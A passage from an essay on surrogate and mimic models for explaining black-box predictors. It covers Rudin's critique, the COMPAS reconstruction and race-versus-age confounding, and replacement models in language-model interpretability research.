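Rudin says that if an explanation agrees with a model 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and nobody can know which to trust. But the user can find the tenth of cases where the answers differ, because anyone who asks for an explanation of a prediction normally has the prediction. If the model classifies a patient as high risk and the surrogate classifies the same patient as low risk, a well-designed program would withhold the surrogate's explanation. It remains uncertain whether the surrogate's reasons are right in the other nine tenths.

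Partial fidelity can also be enough when people use a surrogate to find questions and then put them to the target. Bastani and colleagues did this with the diabetes forest. They did it again, in the workshop paper, with forests that predicted students' grades. In seven of ten extracted trees, gender appeared as a test. The corresponding forests predicted grades that differed by an average of 0.49 points out of 20 between male and female students. Where the tree left gender out, the forests still had an average difference of 0.25 points. So a user who read only the tree would have missed a smaller difference, while one who also queried the forest would have found it. (The difference includes the effect of other features that vary with gender, so it does not show how much the forests used gender itself.)

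This reply works only if someone measures fidelity on the cases that matter. Neither Che and colleagues nor Frosst and Hinton reported fidelity. High average fidelity is not enough, because a surrogate can still fail to reproduce most of its target's errors, as TREPAN's promoter trees did.

### The same answers from different features

The premise about features is the strongest of the three. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal history. Because both are correlated with race in the data, a surrogate could predict the model's outputs fairly well with the rule "this person will be arrested because they are Black". That rule would completely misdescribe the model, which does not use race. The four loan models described earlier are another example of this problem.

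Rudin accuses ProPublica of this mistake and suggests it may be the main flaw that Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp identified in their rejoinder, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) argues that ProPublica's regression assumed a straight-line effect of age on COMPAS scores, that the real effect is curved, and that the race variable picked up the part of the age effect that the straight line missed.

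An invented example shows how this can happen. A score depends only on age. It is 8 at age 20, 4 at age 30 and 2 at age 60. One group has equal numbers of people aged 20 and 30, and the other has equal numbers aged 30 and 60. An ordinary regression on age and group gives this result:

| Group | Age | Real score | Score according to the regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 20 | 8 | 6.5 |
| Younger | 30 | 4 | 5.5 |
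| Older | 30 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Older | 60 | 2 | 1.5 |

The regression subtracts 0.1 points for each year of age and adds 1 point for people in the younger group, although the score is calculated without using group membership. Among people assessed with COMPAS in Broward County, the median age at assessment was 27 for African Americans and 33 for white people.

The criticism is not quite accurate as stated, because ProPublica's published regression put age into three groups (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45) rather than assuming a straight-line effect. But groups that wide leave a similar problem, because the regression treats a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old as the same age and can attribute to race a difference that is due to age.

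### A partial reconstruction of COMPAS

To find the real effect of age, Rudin, Wang and Coker looked at the lowest COMPAS score at each age. According to its published description, COMPAS adds up contributions from age, age at first arrest and several sets of questions, so someone with no criminal history who is arrested for the first time should have the lowest possible score for their age. If COMPAS were linear in age, as the description says, these lowest scores should lie on a straight line. Instead, they lie on a curve that falls by 0.056 points a year up to age 33, by 0.032 until 50, and by 0.021 after that, on the raw scale that COMPAS converts to a score from 1 to 10.

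Rudin and colleagues subtracted this curve and trained four kinds of model to predict the remainder, with and without race.

| Model | Error without race | Error with race |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.572 | 0.562 |
| Random forest | 0.533 | 0.524 |
| Boosted trees | 0.520 | 0.506 |
| Support vector machine | 0.522 | 0.514 |

Since race hardly improved the predictions, they conclude that COMPAS depends on race weakly at most, once one allows for age and criminal history.

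Even if race "hardly" improves the predictions, the difference in scores between groups may matter. If two equally large groups differ by d points for reasons that the other features do not capture, leaving out the group adds d²/4 to the squared error. The table's figures give a d of 0.18 to 0.24 points, about the difference made by being three or four years younger. This estimate is rough, and Rudin and colleagues give no margins of error, but race improved the predictions of all four models, and of all four for the violence score. A race gap of that size is compatible with what ProPublica and Tan and colleagues reported.

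None of this shows that COMPAS has race as an input, and ProPublica itself reported that the questionnaire does not ask about it. Part of the dispute comes from confusing whether the formula uses race with whether Black defendants get higher scores than white defendants with the same age and record. The second question is about COMPAS's outputs, so a surrogate can help to answer it even when the formula is secret. Tan and colleagues included race in the mimic model for this purpose, since a model without race as an input can still pick up racial bias through other features.

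Rudin and colleagues also criticise Tan and colleagues. They think an additive model is probably the right form for COMPAS, but say that its curves cannot be trusted when so many inputs are missing. Apart from age, the data held only four of the 26 questionnaire items behind the general score. If age is correlated with an unrecorded answer about employment, for example, the age curve will include part of the effect of employment. This is a serious problem for reading the curves as COMPAS's formula, but less serious for the comparison with outcomes, because the outcome model lacks the same inputs.

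The results for the Chicago police suggest that the risk is greatest when the real inputs are missing and the surrogate matches the score poorly. The Chicago data included the features that the score used, and the mimic model matched the score well and correctly made no use of race or sex. With COMPAS, most of the inputs were missing and fidelity was poor. Matching outputs never proves that a surrogate uses the right features, but an auditor who has the real inputs and a close match has much better reason to think it does.

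Northpointe's reply partly supported the reconstruction. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), Rudin, Wang and Coker report that the company called the formula in its guide an informal description and said that transformations of the variables were beyond the guide's scope. They take this to mean that age may have a nonlinear effect. Northpointe also said that COMPAS counts arrests, not charges. When the researchers switched to arrests, the effect of criminal history became somewhat clearer.

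The company had a fair complaint about complexity. Rudin points out that if clerks mistype 1% of more than 130 answers, over half of all questionnaires will contain an error. For 130 answers, the figure is 73%. But Equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* had explained in 2018 that most of the 137 items concern a person's needs and do not affect the risk score. For a score based on 26 items, the figure falls to 23%, which is still a large share. The published version of the reconstruction paper says "up to 137 variables".

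### When nobody can replace the target

Rudin's recommendation is for people who can choose which model to use, and defendants, journalists and outside auditors cannot. When a Wisconsin defendant named Loomis challenged the use of COMPAS, the state's Supreme Court allowed it in 2016 because the score was only advisory. The court required reports that include the score to warn that the company keeps the weighting of factors secret. Without access to the model, people like Loomis must choose between an imperfect surrogate and no explanation. Rudin and colleagues also lacked access when they studied COMPAS, and their best evidence against ProPublica's surrogate came from a more careful surrogate of their own, an age curve that approximates part of COMPAS.

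Rudin accepts that some important decisions could require a black box, though she had not come across one. She proposes barring companies from selling a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well, or at least requiring them to report how well readable models do. Either rule would still allow a black box with a surrogate where readable models perform worse. Surrogates can also help to produce the readable models she wants. Frosst and Hinton's trees, like TREPAN's, were more accurate than similar trees trained without a network, and using such a tree to make the decisions, instead of the network, avoids her objection.

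She also suggests calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations, which would prevent some of the confusion. Those terms describe ProPublica's regression well.

Researchers can also use a model's internal activity, along with its outputs, to find out how it reaches its answers. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) proves that, under certain conditions, an algorithm can turn a network into a decision tree in a reasonable (polynomial) amount of time, faster than the best known methods that rely on queries alone. The main one is that the network's internal activity represents the steps of the tree in a simple, linear way.

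### Replacement models inside language models

No readable model can replace a whole large language model, but Anthropic's researchers have built surrogates for its internal steps. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues replaced one kind of layer, the multilayer perceptrons, with a much larger set of units called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and people can often recognise what each responds to, such as a particular city or a rhyme. The researchers trained the features to reproduce the output of each replaced layer, not just the model's final answer. Their best replacement model predicted the same next token as the original in about half of cases. TREPAN's trees matched their networks far more often, but they chose between two classes, while a language model chooses among many thousands of tokens. To study a single prompt, the researchers keep the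 original's attention patterns (which control how information moves between tokens) and add a correction for whatever the features miss. The correction makes this version match the original exactly on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the features explain the answer. The researchers therefore switch features on or off in the original model and check whether its output changes as the replacement model predicts.
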